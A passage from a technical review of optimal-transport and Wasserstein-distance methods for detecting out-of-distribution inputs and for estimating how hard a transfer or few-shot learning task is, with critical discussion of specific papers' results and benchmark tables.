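The calculation makes sense if the entries are treated as equally weighted points on a line. The vector (0.6, 0.8) then has a W1 distance of 0.7 from the zero vector, but so does (0.8, 0.6), because W1 ignores the order of the points. If one coordinate responds to fur and the other to wheels, swapping their values changes what the vector represents but not its score. The distance to zero then measures how evenly a vector's length is spread over its coordinates, not whether the vector lies near the training data. That might still help detect some OOD inputs, if familiar objects activate fewer features more strongly.

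Gao and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the difference between the average scores of in-distribution and OOD inputs, and conclude from it that the score can detect large shifts. An upper bound can't show that, because the actual difference could be zero.

In tests on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the feature part of OTOD alone had an average AUROC of 74.5%, below the 78.6% for top-class confidence. Adding the logits raised it to 78.0%, and adding the probabilities as well raised it to 80.0%. Most of OTOD's performance seems to come from the classifier's outputs.

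### Scoring each input by its share of the transport cost

Another approach solves one transport problem for a whole batch, then scores each input by its part of the transport plan. *OT-DETECTOR* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this with CLIP, which turns both images and text into feature vectors. It transports the test images to the names of the known classes, inserted in phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The transport cost is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors. The method requires no labelled images.

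Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the transport plan, which gives each image two scores: the largest amount of mass it sends to any one class, and 1 minus its share of the total transport cost. An OOD image should spread its mass across many classes and have a higher transport cost. The method also takes 256 random crops of each image and combines the 20 clearest crops that CLIP assigns to the same class as the full image.

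When the known classes were ImageNet's 1,000, OT-DETECTOR averaged 94.5% AUROC and 23.7% FPR95 over four OOD datasets. NegLabel, which compares each image with the class names and thousands of words for other things, averaged 94.2% and 25.4%. MCM, which compares each image only with the class names, averaged 90.8% and 42.7%.

However, Liu and colleagues chose the weights of the two scores separately for each OOD dataset, which isn't possible when the kind of OOD data is unknown. Based on their results for other weights, the best single choice of weights would have given an FPR95 of about 24.8% and an AUROC of 94.2%, only slightly better than NegLabel. The lead was much larger on a harder test with 100 known classes and ten similar OOD classes, where FPR95 was 22.6% for OT-DETECTOR and 40.2% for NegLabel.

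The share of the transport cost, the part closest to a Wasserstein distance, did no better than MCM on its own. Its FPR95 was 43.8% without the crops and 29.3% with them.

A bigger difficulty is that an image's score depends on the rest of the batch. OT-DETECTOR requires every class to receive the same mass. If the classes are cat and dog and the batch has three cats and one dog, a quarter of the mass has to travel from cats to "dog", which makes normal cats look suspicious. With 16 images and 1,000 classes, each image has to spread its mass over at least 63 classes. The FPR95 depends heavily on batch size:

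| Images per batch | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86.6% | 60.4% |
| 128 | 90.3% | 42.8% |
| 1,024 | 92.5% | 32.7% |
| Whole test set | 94.5% | 23.7% |

With 128 images, OT-DETECTOR is about as good as MCM, which can judge each image as it arrives.

*Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2025) transports a batch to the average feature vector of each training class instead of to text. Each input's score is again its share of the transport cost. This score is low for OOD inputs close to a known class, so the method also creates artificial outliers. It places each outlier on the line from a class average through the batch average, beyond the batch average. If the class average is at 0 and the batch average is at 2, for example, the outlier might be at 3. The final score is an input's transport cost to the class averages minus its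 transport cost to the outliers.

Ke and colleagues report better results than 21 earlier detectors. But the outliers are useful only if the batch contains enough OOD inputs to pull its average towards them. The average shifts enough when a benchmark mixes in thousands of images from one OOD dataset, but not when a batch has a single strange image among a thousand normal ones.

### Transport during training

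*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses transport to create training images that should make a classifier less confident. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, turns each training image into a latent vector. The method then transports a uniform distribution onto these vectors, sending equal mass to each. This divides the uniform distribution into cells, one per training image, and the destination changes abruptly at the boundary between two cells.

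For example, the method might map points between 0 and 1 to two latent vectors, sending those below 0.5 to 0 and those above it to 10. To create a sample, it picks a random point, say 0.4, and blends the two vectors according to how close the point is to the centre of each cell, 0.25 and 0.75. The weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so the blend is 3. The decoder turns this into an image with features of both originals. Tang and colleagues use only the 10% of boundaries where the two latent vectors point in the most different directions. Images made this way fill half of each training batch, and the classifier learns to give them equal probabilities for all classes.

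For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced average top-class confidence on house numbers from 84% to 13%. On CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the training data, average confidence fell only from 86% to 65%. Images made by simple blending, without the transport boundaries, reduced confidence much less.

Lower confidence didn't always make OOD images much easier to detect. With ImageNet as the training data, the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets fell only from 65.2% to 63.2%. Test error also rose from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10, from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet, although the paper describes its method as not sacrificing accuracy.

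*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) uses the distance more directly during training. Autoencoders can detect anomalies because they tend to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, but sometimes they learn to reconstruct those well too. The paper defines a distribution concentrated on the inputs that the network reconstructs well, and trains the network to reduce W1 between this distribution and the data. In an experiment on particle collisions, a sharp rise in W1 coincided with a collapse in training that made detection worse. The method scores each input by its reconstruction error, not by W1, which compares the two whole distributions. Both distributions are over the original input features, not latent vectors.

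### Comparison with other detectors

The figures below are for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over four OOD datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. The OTOD figures are averages of Gao and colleagues' results, and the rest come from Ke and colleagues. Top-class confidence has nearly the same scores in both papers (AUROCs of 77.6% and 77.8%), so a rough comparison is reasonable.

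| Detector | Judges | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class confidence | One input | 77.8% | 58.5% |
| Mahalanobis | One input | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | One input | 83.0% | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | One input | 82.4% | 53.6% |
| ViM | One input | 81.6% | 50.8% |
| OTOD | One input | 79.5% | 55.3% |
| DDE | A batch | 95.1% | 23.2% |

Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. Both methods and the nearest-neighbour detector did better than OTOD. Gao and colleagues did not compare OTOD with any of these three detectors.

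DDE estimates a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the test inputs and the training data. Its large lead suggests that using many test inputs together matters more than using optimal transport. Comparing batch methods with single-input methods is unfair, because batch methods have more information.

The plain Mahalanobis detector's poor result depends partly on the network. In Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, its average AUROC was 62.4% with a ResNet-18 and 81.3% with the wider and deeper WideResNet-28. (Their CIFAR-10 table gives identical figures for this detector and another on ResNet-18, so at least one row must be a copying error.) *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance. Across many networks trained on ImageNet, this consistently improved on the plain version and on nearest neighbours, and ViM was the closest competitor from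 outside the Mahalanobis family. Mahalanobis++ is therefore a stronger baseline than the plain version for a new Wasserstein score.

Another option is to estimate how common each latent vector is. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, which performs as well as the best existing detectors. A good density estimate would be low at the centre of the ring, where W2 fails. But density also depends on the representation. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, they all have the same density, but squaring every value gives those near 0 the highest density.

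These error rates matter a great deal when OOD inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the nearest-neighbour detector in the table would flag about 46 of them, along with 495 normal inputs. Fewer than one in ten flagged inputs would be OOD, and the classifier may still label some of those correctly.

### Harmless alarms and missed failures

OOD benchmarks usually label an image by the dataset it comes from, not by whether the model gets it wrong. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) looked for outliers among a classifier's latent vectors and found data that were out of distribution but still "in-task", meaning the model could handle them. It then searched for a geometric property of the latent space that would explain this, but didn't find one.

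A model can also fail on inputs whose features look normal. Suppose an encoder trained to tell cats from dogs gives foxes the same features as dogs. The classifier will confidently label every fox a dog, and no detector that uses only those features can tell the two apart, whether it measures Wasserstein distance, nearest neighbours or density. An attacker can also cause errors with shifts too small to be detected, and the correct labels may change without any change in the features.

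A different encoder might separate foxes from dogs but confuse other inputs. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that earlier work proved no detector can learn to recognise every kind of OOD input perfectly from in-distribution data alone. Without examples of foxes, there may be no way to find out in advance that an encoder confuses them with dogs.

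## Does it measure how hard a task is?

A chemist may want to predict which molecules act on a new protein after testing only a few dozen. How well a model predicts this depends on the task itself and on what the model has already learned from similar tasks. A source-target distance can help estimate only how much the similar tasks contribute.

### Absolute and relative hardness

The absolute hardness of a task is the lowest loss that any model of a chosen kind can reach on it. Its relative hardness is the loss a learner can expect given certain source tasks and a limited number of target examples. Adding a source task can change the relative hardness but not the absolute hardness.

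A source-target distance can't measure a task's absolute hardness, because the distance depends on which source is chosen. If one source is at distance 0 from the target and another is at distance 10, the target's absolute hardness is the same in both cases. The distance from a dataset to itself is always 0, even if its labels are random and no model can predict them.

*Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks* (Tran, Nguyen and Hassner, 2019) estimates absolute hardness from the labels alone. A model can always assign each class a probability equal to its overall frequency, whatever the input. Its cross-entropy loss is then the entropy of the labels, −Σ p log p, so the best model's loss can't be higher than this entropy. The entropy is 0.69 for two equally common classes, 0.20 if one of the two has 95% of the examples, and 4.6 for 100 equally common classes.

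Tran and colleagues tested this on 437 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a face is smiling or whether a bird has a certain marking. In all three of their datasets, tasks with higher label entropy had significantly higher error. But in a yes-or-no task, entropy rises with the share of the rarer answer, and so does the error of a network that always gives the more common answer. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that entropy measures anything more than the share of the rarer answer. In the face dataset, "male" and "attractive" each apply to roughly half of the images, so their entropies are nearly equal, but the networks' error was 1.5% for "male" and 17.7% for "attractive". Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate ignores the input.

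### Few-shot learning in drug discovery

*Quantifying the Hardness of Bioactivity Prediction Tasks for Transfer Learning* (Fooladi, Hirte and Kirchmair, 2024) combines distances to source tasks with a measurement of the target task. It uses FS-Mol, a collection of laboratory results in which each task is to predict which molecules are active against a protein, usually an enzyme. FS-Mol has 4,938 source tasks, most with fewer than 400 molecules, and 157 test tasks.

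Their learner is a prototypical network, trained first on the source tasks. For a new task, it turns the labelled molecules into feature vectors, computes one average for the active molecules and another for the inactive ones, and assigns each further molecule to the class with the nearer average. They compared it with a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, trained only on the new task.

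With 16 labelled molecules, the network's AUROC averaged 0.70 and the forest's 0.58. With 128, the network's lead shrank from 0.12 to 0.09. Among tasks on which the forest scored about 0.60, the network's AUROC minus the forest's ranged from −0.03 to 0.29. Source tasks can therefore help much more on one task than on another that is about equally hard without them.

The hardness score is

chemical distance + protein distance + internal hardness

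with each term rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest test task to 1 for the highest. A task with terms of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 1.3. The equal weights are a choice made for simplicity.

The chemical distance between two tasks is the OTDD between their labelled molecules, after a graph neural network has turned each molecule into a vector. The chemical term is a weighted average of this distance over the ten nearest source tasks, with weights based on how badly a random forest does on each task.

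The protein distance uses ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. ESM-2 produces a vector for each amino acid, and the average of these vectors represents the protein. The term is the average straight-line distance to the ten nearest source tasks. Since each protein is a single point, each of these distances is also W1.

Internal hardness is 1 minus the AUROC of a random forest trained on 16 of the target's own molecules.

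These are the correlations with the network's performance when it has 128 labelled molecules per task:

| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Chemical distance | −0.63 |
| Protein distance | −0.34 |
| Chemical + protein distance | −0.60 |
| All three terms | −0.72 |

Adding internal hardness to the chemical distance helped, because the two are almost uncorrelated (0.02), but adding the protein distance didn't. Internal hardness doesn't involve source tasks, so the best evidence for a source-target distance is the correlation of −0.63, which corresponds to about 40% of the variance.

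Fooladi and colleagues sometimes describe the outcome as the gain over the random forest, but they also report −0.72 for the network's own AUROC. The effect of internal hardness suggests that the outcome is performance rather than gain, because a task that is hard for the forest should leave the network more room to improve on it.

These correlations are easier to interpret than many of those for fine-tuning, because every task has two classes, most have similar numbers of active and inactive molecules, and the network always gets 128 labelled examples. The correlation for all three terms still varied with how the molecules were represented, from −0.54 with standard chemical descriptors to −0.75 with features from a language model trained on molecules written as text.

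Fooladi and colleagues also changed the source tasks while keeping the targets the same. Networks trained on the 50 nearest source tasks had an average AUROC of 0.772, against 0.698 for 50 random tasks and 0.750 for 500 random tasks. The 500 nearest tasks gave 0.794. The targets' absolute hardness can't explain these differences, so they are good evidence that the distances measure something about relative hardness. Computing OTDD for all 775,266 pairs of source and test tasks took about an hour on one graphics processor.

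### When harder tasks look nearer

On images, the ordinary Wasserstein distance has ranked tasks in the wrong order. *Log-Euclidean Signatures for Intrinsic Distances Between Unaligned Datasets* (Shnitzer, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2022) used two benchmarks, FC100 and CIFAR-FS, which split the classes of CIFAR-100 into training and test classes differently. Each task is to tell five classes apart. A network trained on the training classes supplies the features, and a linear classifier learns each new task from 1, 5 or 10 labelled images per class.

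They made 18 new tasks, ranging from five familiar classes to five unfamiliar ones. For each, they computed the average distance to ten training tasks from unlabelled images, then correlated it with accuracy. These are the average correlations over 20 repetitions with one labelled image per class, where −1 is best:

| Distance | FC100 | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | −0.92 | −0.68 |
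| Log-Euclidean signature | −0.93 | −0.67 |

Tasks at a greater Wasserstein distance tended to be easier. To see how this can happen, suppose the encoder places each familiar class at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis. Two easy tasks made up of different familiar classes are then √2, or about 1.41, apart. If the encoder can't tell the unfamiliar classes apart and places them all at the origin, a task made up of them is impossible, but it is only 1 away from either familiar task.

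The Gromov-Wasserstein distance avoids this by comparing shapes instead of positions. It also uses a coupling, but it measures how much the distances between pairs of points change, not how far each point moves. In the example, it is 0 between the two familiar tasks because both consist of five equally spaced points.

The log-Euclidean signature (LES) compares the shapes of two datasets without a coupling. For each dataset, it builds a matrix of the similarities between all pairs of points and lists the logarithms of the matrix's largest eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise its structure. The LES distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists. Five tight, well-separated clusters give five eigenvalues much larger than the rest, wherever the clusters are. Evaluating a new task on FC100 took about 23 seconds with LES, 29 with the Wasserstein distance and 1,569 with Gromov-Wasserstein.

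Shnitzer and colleagues suggest that LES works because it detects clusters. In one example, a new task with 66% accuracy had an LES distance of about 189 from a training task, while a new task with 96% accuracy and clear clusters had a distance below 4. But if every training task has clear clusters, the distance mostly shows whether the new task has them too. Measuring clustering in the new task alone might work just as well.

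The range of tasks also makes the correlations look stronger. Some tasks contain only classes that the network trained on, so a distance can get a high correlation just by separating familiar classes from unfamiliar ones. It might still be poor at ranking tasks in which every class is new.

### Comparing tasks by their attributes

Hu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Task Attribute Distance for Few-Shot Learning*, found a similar problem on photographs of birds. For each distance measure, they selected the 5% of new tasks farthest from the training tasks. If distance indicates hardness, accuracy on these tasks should be below average, but it was 1.2 percentage points higher than average for the Wasserstein distance and 2.8 points higher for FID, averaged over five learning methods. For their own measure, the task attribute distance, it was 7.0 points lower, averaged over six methods.

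The task attribute distance compares classes by attributes such as beak shape or wing colour. For yes-or-no attributes, the distance between two classes is the average difference in how often each attribute is present. If class A is always striped and furry, and class B is always striped but furry only 20% of the time, the distance is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. The method then pairs the classes of one task with those of the other to minimise the average distance. When both tasks have the same number of classes, the result is W1 between the two sets of classes, computed on attributes instead of latent features.

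To save time, Hu and colleagues usually compare only the average attributes of the two tasks. This cut the time for 2,400 new tasks from 1,729 seconds to 0.7 seconds, but it loses information about which attributes occur together, as does the coordinate-by-coordinate distance for wireless data.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the distance grew, for all six learning methods on both birds and scenes. But each plotted point is an average over many tasks, so the plot doesn't show how much individual tasks differ. The paper's error bound doesn't explain the linear trend. Its proof relies on an inequality with a remainder term that equals 2¹⁰⁸ for the 109 bird attributes, while the quantity on the other side never exceeds 2.

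The method needs attributes for every class. When none were available, Hu and colleagues used CLIP to label 14 simple ones, such as "striped" and "metallic". Accuracy still tended to fall as distance increased, but accuracy on the farthest 5% of tasks was only about 3 points below average.

### Combining the distances to many sources

With many source tasks, a measure of hardness has to combine several distances into one number, and the way it combines them can change which target looks easier. Suppose four source tasks are at distances 1, 9, 9 and 9 from target A, and all four are at distance 4 from target B. A should be easier by the minimum distance (1 against 4), but B should be easier by the mean (7 against 4) or by the average of the two nearest (5 against 4).

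Adding an irrelevant source raises the mean distance but not the minimum, so the minimum makes more sense if a learner can ignore sources that don't help. However, the minimum depends on a single estimate, which may be low by chance, and one similar source may not be enough to learn from. Averaging the distances to the k nearest sources is a compromise.

In the drug-discovery study, the correlation for the chemical distance was −0.64 with only the nearest source task, −0.63 with the nearest 10, −0.57 with the nearest 50 and −0.26 with the nearest 1,000. Distances to hundreds of unrelated tasks apparently obscured the useful ones. For the protein distance, the correlation was only −0.28 with the nearest task alone, and using the nearest 10 to 100 tasks worked best.

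In the image experiments on FC100 with one labelled image per class, replacing the mean with the minimum also reduced the Wasserstein distance's correlation from 0.74 to 0.31, which is still in the wrong direction. A task made up of familiar classes may share some of them with one of the ten training tasks, and the minimum picks out that task. For LES, the change made little difference (−0.93 against −0.91).

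Hu and colleagues use the mean distance, and justify it with the average of their error bounds for the individual source tasks. But the smallest of those bounds is at least as tight as their average. They also removed the 36 of 100 source classes that appeared most often in distant tasks. Accuracy rose for two learning methods and fell for three, and the average over all five went from 52.1% to 52.0%. Removing distant sources lowers the mean distance, but here it didn't make the new tasks easier overall.

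Estimating the mean can also require sampling many source tasks. Choosing five classes from 100 gives about 75 million possible source tasks. With a sample of 100 or 1,000 of them, accuracy did not fall steadily with distance, but with 10,000 or more it did.

### Distance to the nearest training example

Zhao, Murty and Manning (2022), in *On Measuring the Intrinsic Few-Shot Hardness of Datasets*, measure distances within the target task instead. Their measure, Spread, is the average distance from each test input to the nearest training input with the same label. Unlike in a transport problem, any number of test inputs can be matched to the same training input. If the training inputs are 0 and 10 and the test inputs are 1 and 2, all with the same label, Spread is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. W1 is (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5, because half of the mass has to go to 10.

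One study first tested whether hardness depends on the dataset or on the learning method. It used several methods to adapt one pretrained language model to 28 datasets, each with 64 training examples per label. The datasets' hardness rankings were largely consistent across methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.77.

Spread's correlation with this shared hardness was 0.47. The best alternative, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on larger and larger portions of the training data, reached 0.36. With only 28 datasets, that difference could be due to chance, but spread was much faster, taking 10 seconds per dataset compared with 1,020.

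The training and test inputs come from the same dataset, so Spread behaves like sampling error. It is large when a class is too varied for 64 examples to cover. It therefore doesn't indicate which source tasks would help, except through the pretrained encoder that supplies the features.

### Using the distance to order training

In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) used OTDD to set a curriculum, the order in which a model sees its training data. The data were 30 image datasets from ten domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. They trained a transformer to classify an image using 25 labelled examples supplied with it. The model trained on each dataset in turn for 20 epochs, without returning to earlier ones.

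All the OTDD orders began with the same dataset. They differed in whether the next dataset was always the nearest to the current one, always the farthest, or alternately the nearest and the farthest. Always choosing the nearest gave the highest final average accuracy, and it also beat grouping the datasets by domain.

The dataset that Braccaioli and colleagues describe as the "easiest" is the one nearest to the previous dataset, and it may still be hard in absolute terms. When they ranked the datasets by how well a small classifier did on each, using features from a pretrained network, going from hard to easy worked better than the reverse. The two results are compatible, since a sequence can begin with hard datasets and still move in small steps. The orders also end with different datasets, which may affect the final accuracy.

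### What a distance leaves out

The number of classes affects how hard a task is, as it did in the fine-tuning experiments. When Hu and colleagues trained on five-class tasks and tested on 20-class ones, the accuracy of one learning method fell by only about one percentage point over the whole range of attribute distances. The distance did not capture the difficulty that the extra classes added.

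Training-set size can also make distance and error rise together, even if the source makes no difference to the learner. On new FC100 tasks, average accuracy was 38% with one labelled image per class, 54% with five and 61% with ten. Sampling error also makes small datasets look farther away.

Label noise limits how well any model can do. Suppose one class is at 0 and the other at 10, and someone flips 20% of the labels at random. The best possible accuracy on the noisy labels is 80%, but the marginal distance from the clean dataset is still 0. OTDD (with p = 1) is 3.2 when the source is clean, so it does reflect the noise. But if the source has the same amount of noise, OTDD is 0 too, even though the best possible accuracy is still 80%.
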